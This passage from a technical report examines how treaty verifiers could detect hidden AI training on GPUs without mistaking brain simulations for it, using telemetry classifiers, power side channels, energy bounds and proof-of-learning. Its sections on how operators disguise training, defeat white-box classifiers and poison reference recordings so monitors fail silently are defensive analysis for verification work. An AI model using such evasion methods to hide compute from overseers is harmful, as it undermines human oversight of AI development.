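Another test withheld one ordinary workload at a time and used a classifier trained on the others to identify it. The average accuracy was 97.6%. This test is closer to the case of an unfamiliar simulator, but its result is still rather optimistic, because the training data contains many workloads similar to a withheld language model and none similar to a spiking simulation.

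The classifier outputs a probability, so a verifier can choose the threshold for flagging a workload. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. Some of those extra false alarms could be neuroscientists' simulations.

### Results against disguised training

The study also pitted the classifier against an evader over five rounds. In each round, the authors invented new disguises for training and then improved the classifier. The results cover 20 families of disguise, which fall into a few broad categories:

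| Category of disguise | Detected by the first classifier | Detected by a later classifier that had not seen that family |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip is used | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating or mixing in other work | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
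| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

(The ranges run from the worst result to the best. The first column counts variants within a family separately, and the second uses family averages.)

Excluding the last row, the later classifiers caught 95.2% of the training on average. The worst result was 42.6%, against an evader who knew how the classifier worked and fine-tuned a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Once a classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every use of that disguise.

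Disguising AI training takes extra chip time, since the chip must do other work, wait, or train less efficiently. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes evasion uneconomic for the largest models, but they don't measure how much extra time it takes.

All these tests ran on single machines with at most eight Nvidia GPUs, but the draft treaty's monitoring begins above 16 H100s. The largest brain simulations so far, CerebroSim and the mouse cortex on Fugaku, ran on supercomputers without GPUs, so the verifier would have no GPU counters to read.

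### Why arithmetic intensity is not enough

Training typically has high arithmetic intensity, but so do some other neural network workloads, so this simpler measure can't reliably identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training neural network configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the range that training occupies. Language models reading a prompt in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly.

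Low values are also ambiguous, since text generation and spike delivery both produce them. A verifier who sees a low value can be fairly confident that the chip isn't spending most of its time on large matrix products, but can't tell whether it is simulating neurons or generating text.

None of the 286 configurations was a neural simulation. Ordinary spike delivery would stay far below the training range, but a simulator that runs hundreds of copies of a network through one matrix could enter it. Distinguishing that simulator from training would then require other evidence.

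### What the classifier might make of a simulation

Nobody has reported running the classifier on a simulator that has filled a GPU's memory with synapses and is delivering spikes, so what follows is inferred from the classifier's design and how simulators behave.

Memory use would be high and steady. GPU utilization would probably be close to 100%, because Nvidia defines it as the share of time any program is running on the chip, however few of the chip's circuits are busy. Power draw might be moderate, since the GeNN run described earlier drew more than half of its card's rated power. The matrix units would be idle, which ought to be the best clue that this isn't AI training, but none of the nine counters measures their activity. Rahman and Tajdari write that stage one relies partly on sustained use of the matrix units, but their classifier can detect this only indirectly, for example through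 power.

In the recordings, the closest match to a large spiking simulation might well be a language model generating text. Both fill memory, read it constantly and leave the matrix units waiting for data. An n-body simulation, by contrast, typically does a lot of arithmetic on a small amount of data. Stage one could therefore easily mistake a large spiking simulation for machine learning. A small one might be easier to distinguish. The cortical microcircuit's synapses, for example, fit into about 2 gigabytes, far less memory than a large language model uses.

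If stage one made this mistake, stage two would have to label the simulation as training or inference, its only two labels. The simulator's speed probably makes the training label less likely. In the fastest GPU run of the microcircuit, one reading per second would cover some 37,000 steps, so the signals would be almost flat as long as the simulated network's activity stayed steady. That seems more like continuous inference than training, which pauses to save or test the model.

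The individual phases of a training step are also hard to see at this rate. Readings taken once a second can reveal only rhythms with periods longer than two seconds. The 1.6-second training step in the earlier example would appear, if at all, as a false rhythm with a period of about 2.7 seconds.

Some simulations could be mistaken for training. In deep sleep, the cortex produces slow waves about once a second. The macaque model took 15 seconds to compute one simulated second, so if a model of that speed reproduced those waves, its power draw might rise and fall about every 15 seconds. A regular rhythm in power is one of the signs the classifier uses to identify training.

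The more general argument for the classifier is based on energy use. When one model processes a fixed amount of text, a training step takes about three times as much computation as inference. Rahman and Tajdari consider this a physical constraint that no evader can escape, but a verifier usually knows neither the model nor the amount of text, and the extra energy may show up as a longer run instead of a higher power draw. A spiking simulation processes no text, so the verifier can't apply the ratio to it.

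If the classifier misclassified a brain simulation as inference, the work would not violate a cap on training. The operator could still be in trouble, because the label would contradict a declaration that the chips were running a brain simulation.

The obvious remedy is to record spiking simulations and add them to the data. This would take little compute, since the original collection took 117 GPU-hours. A useful set would include simple and detailed neurons, quiet and rhythmic networks, and simulators written in machine-learning frameworks. It should also cover several GPU models, because classifiers trained on data from a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, while those trained on data from eight GPU models scored at least 99.4% on the ninth.

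Adding simulations would also give evaders something new to imitate. The first classifier caught only 18% to 27% of training that imitated Fourier transforms or mining. A later one, trained on other disguises, caught 99.1%. The same experiments could test whether it would do as well against training disguised as neural simulation.

### Probing a chip that the verifier does not trust

An operator who controls the machine might forge these readings; a later section examines hardware remedies. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for evidence that a verifier could use without trusting either the GPU or its host computer. They propose giving the GPU extra work and timing the reply, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else.

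They built four such probes, which strain different parts of the chip:

- A proof-of-work puzzle makes the GPU try many inputs until one gives an output below a set target. If each try succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p tries on average, so the verifier can set how much work it demands. The puzzle also uses a lot of memory.
- A delay puzzle consists of a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result. It occupies the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units.
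- A matrix puzzle makes the GPU multiply large matrices and occupies the matrix units. The verifier can check the product C = AB without repeating the multiplication, by choosing a random vector r and testing whether A(Br) equals Cr. For matrices with n rows, this takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³.
- A memory test places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable moments, demands an answer that depends on it. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had been moved out to the host computer.

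The matrix puzzle looks particularly promising for telling brain simulations from AI training, because it tests the matrix units, which the nine counters miss. Ordinary spike delivery should slow the matrix puzzle less than the delay puzzle, which competes with it for the same general-purpose units. Large-scale AI training should slow the matrix puzzle a great deal. This is again inference, and it would fail for simulations that generate random connections on matrix units, as CerebroSim does.

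The memory test would seriously burden operators, because a 60-gigabyte block on an 80-gigabyte H100 leaves only 20 gigabytes for their own work. A mouse brain simulation that needs 1 to 2 terabytes would take 50 to 100 GPUs instead of 13 to 25. The other three probes run continuously, so they consume power and slow legitimate work.

Monfared and colleagues tested their probes on language-model inference, where the delays grew with the size of the model, but not on training or simulation. They set no thresholds and report no rates of missed violations or false alarms. The probes have therefore so far been shown only to detect that a chip is busy, though they might also help identify what it is doing.

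### Whether the classifier can stay secret

The worst result in the study of disguised training, the 42.6%, came from a white-box attack, in which the evader knew the classifier's internal workings. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That view is reasonable for a cloud company watching its own customers, because the company can keep its classifier private and retrain it whenever it likes.

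Rival states, by contrast, would not let each other judge their data centres with a secret program, since it might be biased towards accusations or collect more than it should. Both sides would want to inspect the classifier before agreeing to it, and any operator backed by either government could then learn how it works without having to steal it. The white-box attack is therefore the normal case under a treaty, and a verifier should plan around the results in the last row of the table, not the 95.2%. The authors have in any case released their own classifier and invited others to defeat it.

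However, the 42.6% comes only from fine-tuning on single GPUs, while a cap is mainly meant to stop large training runs. The results for several GPUs were much better, but the evader in those tests did not know the classifier's internals. Nobody has yet measured how well a public classifier would detect a large training run designed to defeat it.

Long runs give the verifier more chances to expose the training. Ten windows would expose it with a probability of 99.6% if each had an independent 42.6% chance, but the real figure could be much lower because a disguise that fools a classifier once will often fool it again for the same reason. The inefficiency of disguised training is also a weaker deterrent between states, because a government that expects a military advantage may be willing to train slowly and waste most of its chips.

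A treaty could make the method public but keep the sampling unpredictable. Both sides would know what the classifier measures and how it decides, but the operator would not know which periods the verifier would examine. This restores some of the advantage of secrecy without requiring either side to accept a hidden rule. How much it restores would depend on whether the evader has to maintain the disguise all the time, and on how burdensome that is.

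A public classifier benefits neuroscientists because they can run it on their own simulators before an inspector does, find out which ones raise false alarms, and supply the recordings needed to correct the classifier.

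## Measuring power from outside the chip

An operator who controls a machine can forge the readings its chips report. The electricity flowing into a chip is harder to fake, since every operation uses energy and a verifier can measure the current with its own sensor. Such a sensor might show what type of work the chip is doing, how much of it, or whether the work matches the operator's declaration. Studies in 2026 tested all three uses. None recorded a whole spiking simulation, but one recorded several of the operations that simulators consist of.

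### The type of work on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. It can't measure a steady current, so it doesn't reveal the chip's average power. It does follow fluctuations from 34 cycles a second to 30 million. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, sampled about 10 million times a second. Of these, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI programs. The AI recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

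Their classifier is a random forest with the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's. It uses 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute size of the signal. Fourteen give the share of the signal's power in successive frequency bands, and others describe how regularly the current rises and falls. On language models left out of its training data, the classifier was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

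Training stood out mainly through the optimizer update. The update spends most of its time moving numbers through memory, so the current drops and its fluctuations shift towards lower frequencies. In all phases of AI work, nearly all of the signal's power was below 20 kHz, so the verifier doesn't need very fast equipment. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still about 95%.

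The 25 non-AI programs include an idle GPU, matrix multiplication, sorting and Fourier transforms. Several others closely match jobs inside a spiking simulator:

| Recorded operation | Corresponding job in a simulator |
|---|---|
| Reading from random memory addresses (gather) | Looking up the synapses of neurons that fired |
| Writing to random memory addresses (scatter) | Adding input to the target neurons' buffers |
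| Many threads updating the same address (contended atomics) | Adding up spikes that reach one neuron together |
| Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector | Delivering spikes when the program stores connections as a sparse matrix |
| Generating random numbers | Supplying random background input |

Each program ran alone in a loop, whereas a simulator cycles through several such operations in every time step, so its power draw also repeats with each step. In the fastest GPU run of the cortical microcircuit, a step took 27 microseconds, which would give a frequency of about 37 kHz. The macaque model took 15 seconds per simulated second. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each step would take 1.5 milliseconds to compute, giving a frequency of about 670 Hz, well inside the range where AI work produces most of its signal.

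The classifier would still probably label an ordinary spiking simulation as non-AI, because all the recordings dominated by scattered memory access belong to that class. But this may partly reflect a gap in the data. The inference recordings include only forward passes over whole prompts, which are heavy in arithmetic, and omit text generation, which is limited by memory and probably looks more like a simulation. A verifier monitoring real data centres would have to add text generation to the AI class, which might move the boundary closer to the simulators. Adding simulators at the same time would make sense, as it would for the telemetry classifier.

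Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The disguises broke up or slowed the training step, or mixed it with inference, and reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the models they timed. They tested the classifier on each of the four disguises after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. It detected 48% to 88% under the other, in which the evader adjusted only a small set of added weights amid long stretches of inference.

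They raised this to at least 98% with a rule that looks for a single optimizer update. The rule measures the depth of the largest brief dip in the current:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median of the recording)

The rule changes a recording's label from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and consists mostly of frequencies below 10 kHz. The cut-off for depth was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the version of the classifier, and the hidden updates typically reached 0.68. Gargiulo and Kulp set the cut-off so that none of the ordinary inference or non-AI recordings triggered the rule. A simulated network that falls silent for a moment might trigger it, because the chip has no spikes to deliver until activity resumes. If the classifier had labelled the simulation as inference, the rule would then replace a harmless mistake with a false report of training.

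### The rhythm of a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every GPU requires physical access to every machine, and probably inspectors who stay on site. A meter on the building's supply would be much less intrusive, but total consumption reveals little about the type of work. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously, which the electricity company would notice but couldn't distinguish from other industrial loads of that size. At the same rate, a human-scale brain simulation running on 16,000 to 32,000 H100s would draw 16 to 32 megawatts, and so would AI training on the same chips.

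The variation in the load is more informative. In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time and then all exchange gradients. Power drops by about 30% during each exchange, roughly once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). The detector has to allow for drift in the rhythm, since one slow chip or a change in temperature can alter the length of every step.

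The detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping segments of 16 seconds. In each segment j, it computes how far the power at each frequency k rises above the median for that segment, on a logarithmic scale. Call this contrast L(k, j). It then finds the path through the N segments that collects the most contrast while changing frequency as little as possible:

V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

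A steady or slowly drifting rhythm produces a high score V, while random fluctuations score lower because no smooth path can follow them for long.

In simulated recordings, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% against inference. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid a large share of the training. It concealed at most 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring caught 87% of such runs. This disguise didn't slow the chips, but in a small experiment it took 93% more computation to train a model to the same quality. A mathematical model generated all the power data. Its training half is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves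 and haven't checked it against real traces.

The detector responds to a regular cycle, whatever causes it. The same paper tested five artificial loads that train no model but have such a cycle, including one that represented a loop of non-AI operations. Three classifiers that had perfectly separated training from inference labelled all five as training in at least 97% of the recordings. The non-AI loop was the training model with its edges smoothed, so the classifiers were almost certain to label it as training. The test does not show whether real scientific programs produce such cycles.

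The simulator's time step is far too short for the meter to resolve, but rhythms in the simulated brain tissue could cause errors in this detector, as they could in the telemetry classifier. If the computer needs s seconds for each simulated second, a brain rhythm of frequency f appears in the power draw at f/s. The detector searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. For a simulation that runs in real time, that range includes the slow waves of deep sleep. For the macaque model, which takes 15 seconds per simulated second, it corresponds to brain rhythms between 4.5 and 25.5 Hz. At that speed, the alpha rhythm of a resting human brain, about 10 Hz, would appear at 0.67 Hz, well within the detector's range.

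Such a rhythm would matter only if it changed the power draw enough to detect from outside the chip. The chips in a cluster have to stay in step to exchange spikes, so their power fluctuations could add up as they do in training. But if different simulated brain areas oscillate out of phase, their fluctuations would partly cancel. A verifier could check this by metering a large simulation of an oscillating network for five minutes.

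### How much hidden work a power reading allows

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same three researchers, studies whether a verifier can calculate the amount of computation from the energy a chip consumes. In the paper's scenario, the verifier knows that the operator's declared work ran, and the question is how much more could have run without a suspicious rise in energy use.

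The total energy E over some period is

E = r_d·C_d + r_h·C_h + E₀

where C_d is the number of declared operations, C_h the number of hidden ones, r_d and r_h the energy per operation of each, and E₀ the overhead, such as leakage and idle power. The verifier knows E and C_d. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, the distance that data travels on the chip and the supply voltage, all of which the operator controls. The verifier can therefore raise an alarm only if E exceeds the most that honest work could use:

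E ≤ r_max·C_d + E₀,max

A cheating operator would run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and spend the difference on hidden work. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

C_h ≤ [(r_max − r_min)·C_d + (E₀,max − E₀,min)] / r_h,min

Now divide by the number of operations the chip could perform at full speed in the declared number format. Let u be the share of that capacity which the declared work uses, F the chip's full speed in operations per second, ΔP₀ the uncertainty in overhead power, and β the hidden work as a share of capacity. The energy limit becomes

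β ≤ u·(r_max − r_min)/r_h,min + ΔP₀/(r_h,min·F)

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so

β ≤ (1 − u)·γ

where γ is the speed of the hidden number format relative to the declared one. The true limit is whichever is smaller. More declared work provides more cover for hidden energy use but leaves less time for hidden computation.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the inputs on Nvidia A100s. Declared 16-bit matrix products used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, hidden 8-bit products used as little as 0.51, and the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and twice that in 8-bit format. With these figures, the two limits are about 2.14u + 0.26 and 2(1 − u), which meet at u = 0.42, where β is 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter can't rule out hidden work that exceeds what the whole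 chip could do in its declared format.

No real schedule is likely to reach every extreme at once. In a test, the researchers could hide at most 0.41 of the chip's capacity alongside declared work that used 21.6% of it. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

If the verifier knows the operator's clock speed, rerunning the declared work and measuring the energy it uses lowers the bound from about 1 to 0.34. The bound falls to 0.071 if the hidden work also uses at least as much energy per operation as a real transformer layer, the building block of a language model, and to 0.059 if the verifier also assumes that the card was never cold. No deployable method can yet establish the clock speed from outside the chip, and without it the bound stays at about 1.

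For a declared brain simulation that uses 1% of an A100's arithmetic capacity (u = 0.01), the formula gives a bound of 0.28, almost all of it from the overhead. This is misleadingly low because the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules comes from matrix products, which reuse each number many times. The GeNN run of the microcircuit reportedly used 74,000 picojoules per synaptic event, which involves only a couple of operations. Kimpson and colleagues expect the effect of data location, just 4% in their tests, to be much larger in programs limited by memory.

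It is safer to work in watts. Suppose that the simulation draws about 150 watts above the overhead, and that the verifier can predict this only to within 20% either way because it depends on how often the neurons fire. That leaves an uncertainty of 60 watts, plus the 41 watts of overhead. At the energy costs measured on the A100, those 101 watts could pay for:

| Hidden work | Energy per operation (picojoules) | Trillion operations per second | Share of 16-bit capacity |
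|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit products of zeros | 0.51 | 198 | 64% |
| 16-bit products of zeros | 0.76 | 133 | 43% |
| 8-bit transformer layers processing real text | 2.53 | 40 | 13% |

Multiplying zeros achieves nothing, so the last row is the most realistic. Even so, if 1,000 such chips ran the simulation and their slack added up, the operator could hide 10^22 operations, the draft treaty's lower threshold, in about three days. This is possible because the simulation does so little arithmetic that nearly all the matrix units are free.

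Memory is a better safeguard here than energy. Training needs memory for the model, its gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A simulation that fills the GPU's memory with synapses leaves no room for these, but a small simulation on a large GPU can leave enough. The formula doesn't account for memory use, so a verifier who could confirm that the memory was full would have grounds to lower the limit.

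Rerunning the simulation on trusted hardware would help predict its power draw. If the rerun cut the uncertainty in that prediction from 60 watts to 5, the amount of transformer work that could be hidden would fall from 13% of capacity to about 6%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead, and no declaration about the simulation can reduce that part.

### Comparing the current with the declaration

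A verifier can also compare the current with recordings of the declared work, without estimating the type or amount of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this signature check on one H200 with the same kind of coil. The declared work was a small language model generating text, processing prompts or standing idle.

The check uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits a set of data points at random until each is alone. An unusual point takes fewer splits to isolate, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson fitted the forest to five-second windows of declared work, with no examples of training, and set the threshold so that 5% of windows from separate recordings of declared work scored above it. The two sets of recordings together form the reference.

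The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training. When run continuously, it raised an alarm if at least three of five successive windows, taken a second apart, exceeded the threshold. It caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle and less than half an hour was text generation, so the false-alarm rate in a busy data centre is still uncertain.

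The result on undeclared non-AI work matters most to neuroscientists. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran matrix products, memory-heavy operations and other programs missing from the declaration. This was correct, since the alarm means only that the work is undeclared. But these programs scored in the same range as training, so the verifier couldn't tell from the score whether training or some other program had caused the alarm. An undeclared brain simulation would almost certainly set off the alarm too, and its operator would then have to explain it.

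Declaring the simulation is a better defence than relying on a general classifier to recognise it. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained only on ordinary recordings labelled 2.4% of the declared prompt processing as training, but missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. The hardened one, also trained on disguised workloads, caught that run but labelled 100% of the prompt processing as training. The comparison is imperfect because the two laboratories used different sampling rates and filters, and the rebuilt method reached only 91% accuracy on the original data. The result is still worrying because the inference in the published recordings was also prompt processing. If a hardened classifier can mislabel a familiar kind of lawful work, its makers can hardly guarantee that it will label a spiking simulation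 correctly.

### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends entirely on its reference, which can fail in two ways. It can cause an alarm during declared work, in which case the verifier at least knows that something is wrong. It can also cause the monitor to miss hidden training, which is worse because the verifier gets no warning.

Kimpson produced both by leaving out some of the declared work:

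| Recordings in the fit | Recordings used for the threshold | Detection of training that shares the chip with inference | Result on declared idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompts, idle | Text generation, idle | 100% | One false alarm in 8.35 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | 100% | Alarm on 99.97% of the time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | 0% | No alarms |

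In the last row, the forest was fitted without idle recordings, so it gave idle windows high scores. Those windows also helped set the threshold, which rose above their scores and those of hidden training. This monitor therefore missed all 188 training episodes, though it looked as healthy as the working one.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference. When training made up only about 5% of the threshold recordings, the check no longer caught the disguised run that was hardest to detect. Verifiers therefore need to witness the recordings and make sure no training happens during them.

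They should also occasionally test the monitor on work they know to be training, which is called a positive control. In the last row of the table, this test exposed the fault because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. With the contaminated threshold, the monitor missed the disguised run but still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so the test did not reveal the problem. A control therefore has to resemble the declared work about as closely as the hidden training would.

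### Reference recordings for a brain simulation

Text generation gave much the same signal on all four days that Kimpson recorded it. A simulation may be less consistent, because its workload depends on what the simulated neurons do. As *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) puts it in a rule of thumb, computing cost is roughly proportional to the number of synaptic events:

events = neurons × synapses per neuron × average firing rate × simulated time

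Doubling the firing rate doubles the work of delivering spikes. The effect on the current depends on how the operator runs the program. A simulation held to real time would do more work each second, so its power would rise. A simulation run as fast as possible would keep the chip busy throughout and take longer over each step, which would lower the frequency of its rhythm. If neurons in the microcircuit fired three times as often and delivery took up nearly the whole step, the rhythm would drop from 37 kHz to around 12 kHz. The frequency bands in Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier each span a factor of about 2.5, so this drop would move the signal into a different band. A monitor fitted only to quiet activity could flag the busier network as undeclared work.

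Published energy measurements don't show how large these changes are. Schöfmann and colleagues measured their processors' power ten times a second while simulating 15 minutes of activity, but added up the readings because they were interested in efficiency. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* assumes constant power throughout the run.

A verifier would have to record every state that the simulation is likely to enter, including building the network, starting up, running without a stimulus, responding to weak and strong stimuli, oscillating and saving results. Start-up should be recorded separately because the only text-generation windows that Kimpson's check flagged were the first in each run. Each state should appear both in the fit and in the recordings that set the threshold. If a rare burst of synchronised firing occurred only in the threshold recordings, it could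 raise the threshold, as the idle windows did, and prevent the monitor from detecting training even if no one had cheated.

The recordings should also come from several days. When Kimpson fitted a reference to about four minutes of a single run, it flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. Each of his recordings lasted about 14 minutes, so recording ten states of a simulation on three days would take about seven hours. That is practical for one GPU, but a cluster may need more recordings. In the macaque model, each GPU simulates a different brain area with its own connections and firing rates, so a recording from one GPU may not work as a reference for another.

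If the operator chose all the stimuli, it could include extreme ones to broaden the reference and leave more room for hidden work. The verifier could instead randomly pick stimuli and seeds from the declared range. A later stimulus outside that range would cause an alarm unless the operator amended the declaration first.

Simulations with a plasticity rule pose a harder problem. The program has to change synapses as well as read them, so each spike causes more memory traffic. Firing rates may also shift as the connections change, so a reference recorded on the first day might no longer match on the tenth. The verifier could periodically record a new reference, starting from a saved state of the network. But the operator could hide training in any new recording, so inspectors would have to witness each one.

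Adding states to the reference also makes the check less sensitive, and there isn't much sensitivity to lose. Even with only three kinds of declared work, the lowest score of Kimpson's hardest disguised run was 0.017 above the top of the threshold's margin of error, while declared work scored from 0.39 to 0.68. Before relying on the check for a simulation, a verifier should run a small training job alongside the simulation and see whether the check detects it.

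## Proof of training and re-running a declared simulation

In the checks described so far, a verifier monitors a chip and infers what it is doing. An operator can also keep a record of the work, so that a verifier can later repeat parts of it on trusted hardware and compare the results. AI researchers have developed this approach, called re-execution, mainly to prove that a training run happened as stated. The operator of a brain simulation needs to show that no training happened, which is harder to prove with records alone.

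### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the scheme on which most later work builds. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to let a company check training that it had farmed out to other people's computers. During training, the operator saves:

- a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the weights, every k steps;
- the order in which the program used the training examples;
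- a hash of those examples, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of them;
- the settings of the run, such as the size of the weight updates.

The verifier begins with the starting weights. They must look like random numbers of the declared kind, or come with a proof of their own if the run continued from an existing model. The verifier then selects some segments, each lying between two neighbouring checkpoints. For each one, it loads the first checkpoint, repeats the k steps with the recorded examples, and compares its result W′ with the operator's next checkpoint W. It accepts the segment if

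d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a threshold.

Jia and colleagues re-run the segments in which the weights changed most. If a pass through the data takes S steps, with a checkpoint every k steps, and the verifier re-runs Q of the segments between checkpoints, it repeats a fraction Qk/S of the training. With 390 steps per pass, a checkpoint every 39 steps and one segment re-run from each pass, the check takes a tenth as much computing as the training.

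The threshold is necessary because two honest runs rarely produce identical weights. Computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, explain that machine-learning software often tries several versions of an operation just before a run and picks the fastest, and that these versions may add numbers in different orders.

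The differences accumulate over a run, so the verifier has to check short segments. Jia and colleagues measured the error in a small image classifier as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating one step gave an error of 0.1%, while repeating all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights gave an error of about 96%. Restricting the software to operations with a fixed order reduced the error for the whole run to 57%, but slowed the training and made the model less accurate.

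Other researchers showed that operators could forge these proofs. Later schemes fix more of the run in advance, choose segments at random or allow much smaller errors. Suliman and colleagues found that known forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than honest re-runs did, so a verifier who first measures the honest error can set δ low enough to catch them. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that prescribes the random seeds and checks random stages of the run. The scheme is meant only to make cheating unprofitable, which may be enough in a market for computing power, but a state might value a secret model more than any penalty it could expect.

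### Proving which data a model learned from

A regulator may also want to know what data a model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the regulator asks the operator for the training data, code and checkpoints, and looks for signs that the model learned from that data in the order the operator reported.

Their main test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For an example x, they define

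memorization of x = average error on unseen examples − error on x

In experiments with language models, this value peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on x, then slowly faded. If the operator claims that a segment used certain examples but the next checkpoint shows no such peak, the claim is probably false. The verifier can test a small sample of examples from every segment and reserve re-runs, which take more computation, for suspicious segments. The check can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

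The operator must also commit to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise it could pick a convenient starting point and construct a false training history that ends in the same model.

A simulation with fixed connections has no training examples to memorize, so the memorization test doesn't apply to it. The fixed seed is still relevant because simulators also use random numbers, for instance to generate background input.

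### Zero-knowledge proofs and exact re-runs

Both schemes require the operator to reveal its model and data, at least inside a secure facility. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a cryptographic proof that a program produced a certain output, and the verifier can check it without learning the private inputs.

Generating a proof still takes a great deal of computation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper also drafted under the title *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, reports that proving one forward pass of a language model with 13 billion weights takes about 803 GPU-seconds. If that pass covers 2,000 tokens, an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed can compute it in about 0.13 seconds, so the proof takes roughly 6,000 times as much GPU time. Existing systems prove inference or the fine-tuning of a few added weights,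 and at this rate proving a complete large training run would be infeasible.

Sampling makes such proofs more practical for inference. By the draft's estimate, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day, chosen at random from a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's inference broke the rules.

A less demanding alternative is to re-run the work inside a secure facility and make the rounding match exactly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that operators avoid arithmetic whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first, and record everything else that affects the order. Operators can also compute with extra precision and record which way they rounded borderline values, so that a verifier with a different GPU can make the same choices. If the results match bit for bit, δ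 can be zero and the two sides need to compare only hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites software from the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that this is possible in a large commercial model with little loss of speed.

### From proving training to ruling it out

Suppose an operator simulates a mouse brain every morning and trains a language model every afternoon. It could give the verifier a complete and accurate log of the simulation, and the verifier could re-run all of it without finding an error. The log rules out training only if the simulation accounts for all the chips' time and leaves no spare capacity for training alongside it.

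*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an accounting scheme for large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google DeepMind.) Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, using the kind of secure logging discussed in the next section. The operator keeps a detailed enough record of each training run to prove which run produced a given snapshot. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can assemble a large untracked stock. A snapshot that doesn't match any declared run is a sign of hidden work.

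On a chip running a brain simulation, the snapshot would contain voltages and synapses. The operator would have to show that the declared simulation produces the same contents at that moment. If the chip had stored only a hash, a one-bit difference would make the comparison fail.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends this accounting to inference and to programs that aren't AI. It divides the verifier's job into checking that declared work is genuine, checking that it obeys the rules, accounting for all use of known data centres, and finding hidden ones. Since a verifier may not trust the chips to log their own activity, the paper also considers three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chip.

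One way is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

This would fail badly for a spiking simulation if the verifier assumed the utilization typical of AI. The fastest GPU run of the cortical microcircuit used roughly 0.05% of its card's rated speed. At an assumed 40%, each hour of that simulation would account for only about 4.5 seconds of the card's time, and the verifier would suspect the operator of hiding what the card did for the rest of the hour.

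The verifier could also estimate the total number of operations from energy use, but the bounds in the previous section are too loose for this. Counting the hours in which power or network traffic matched the declared work would repeat the signature check.

A better measure for simulations is the time that a good simulator needs:

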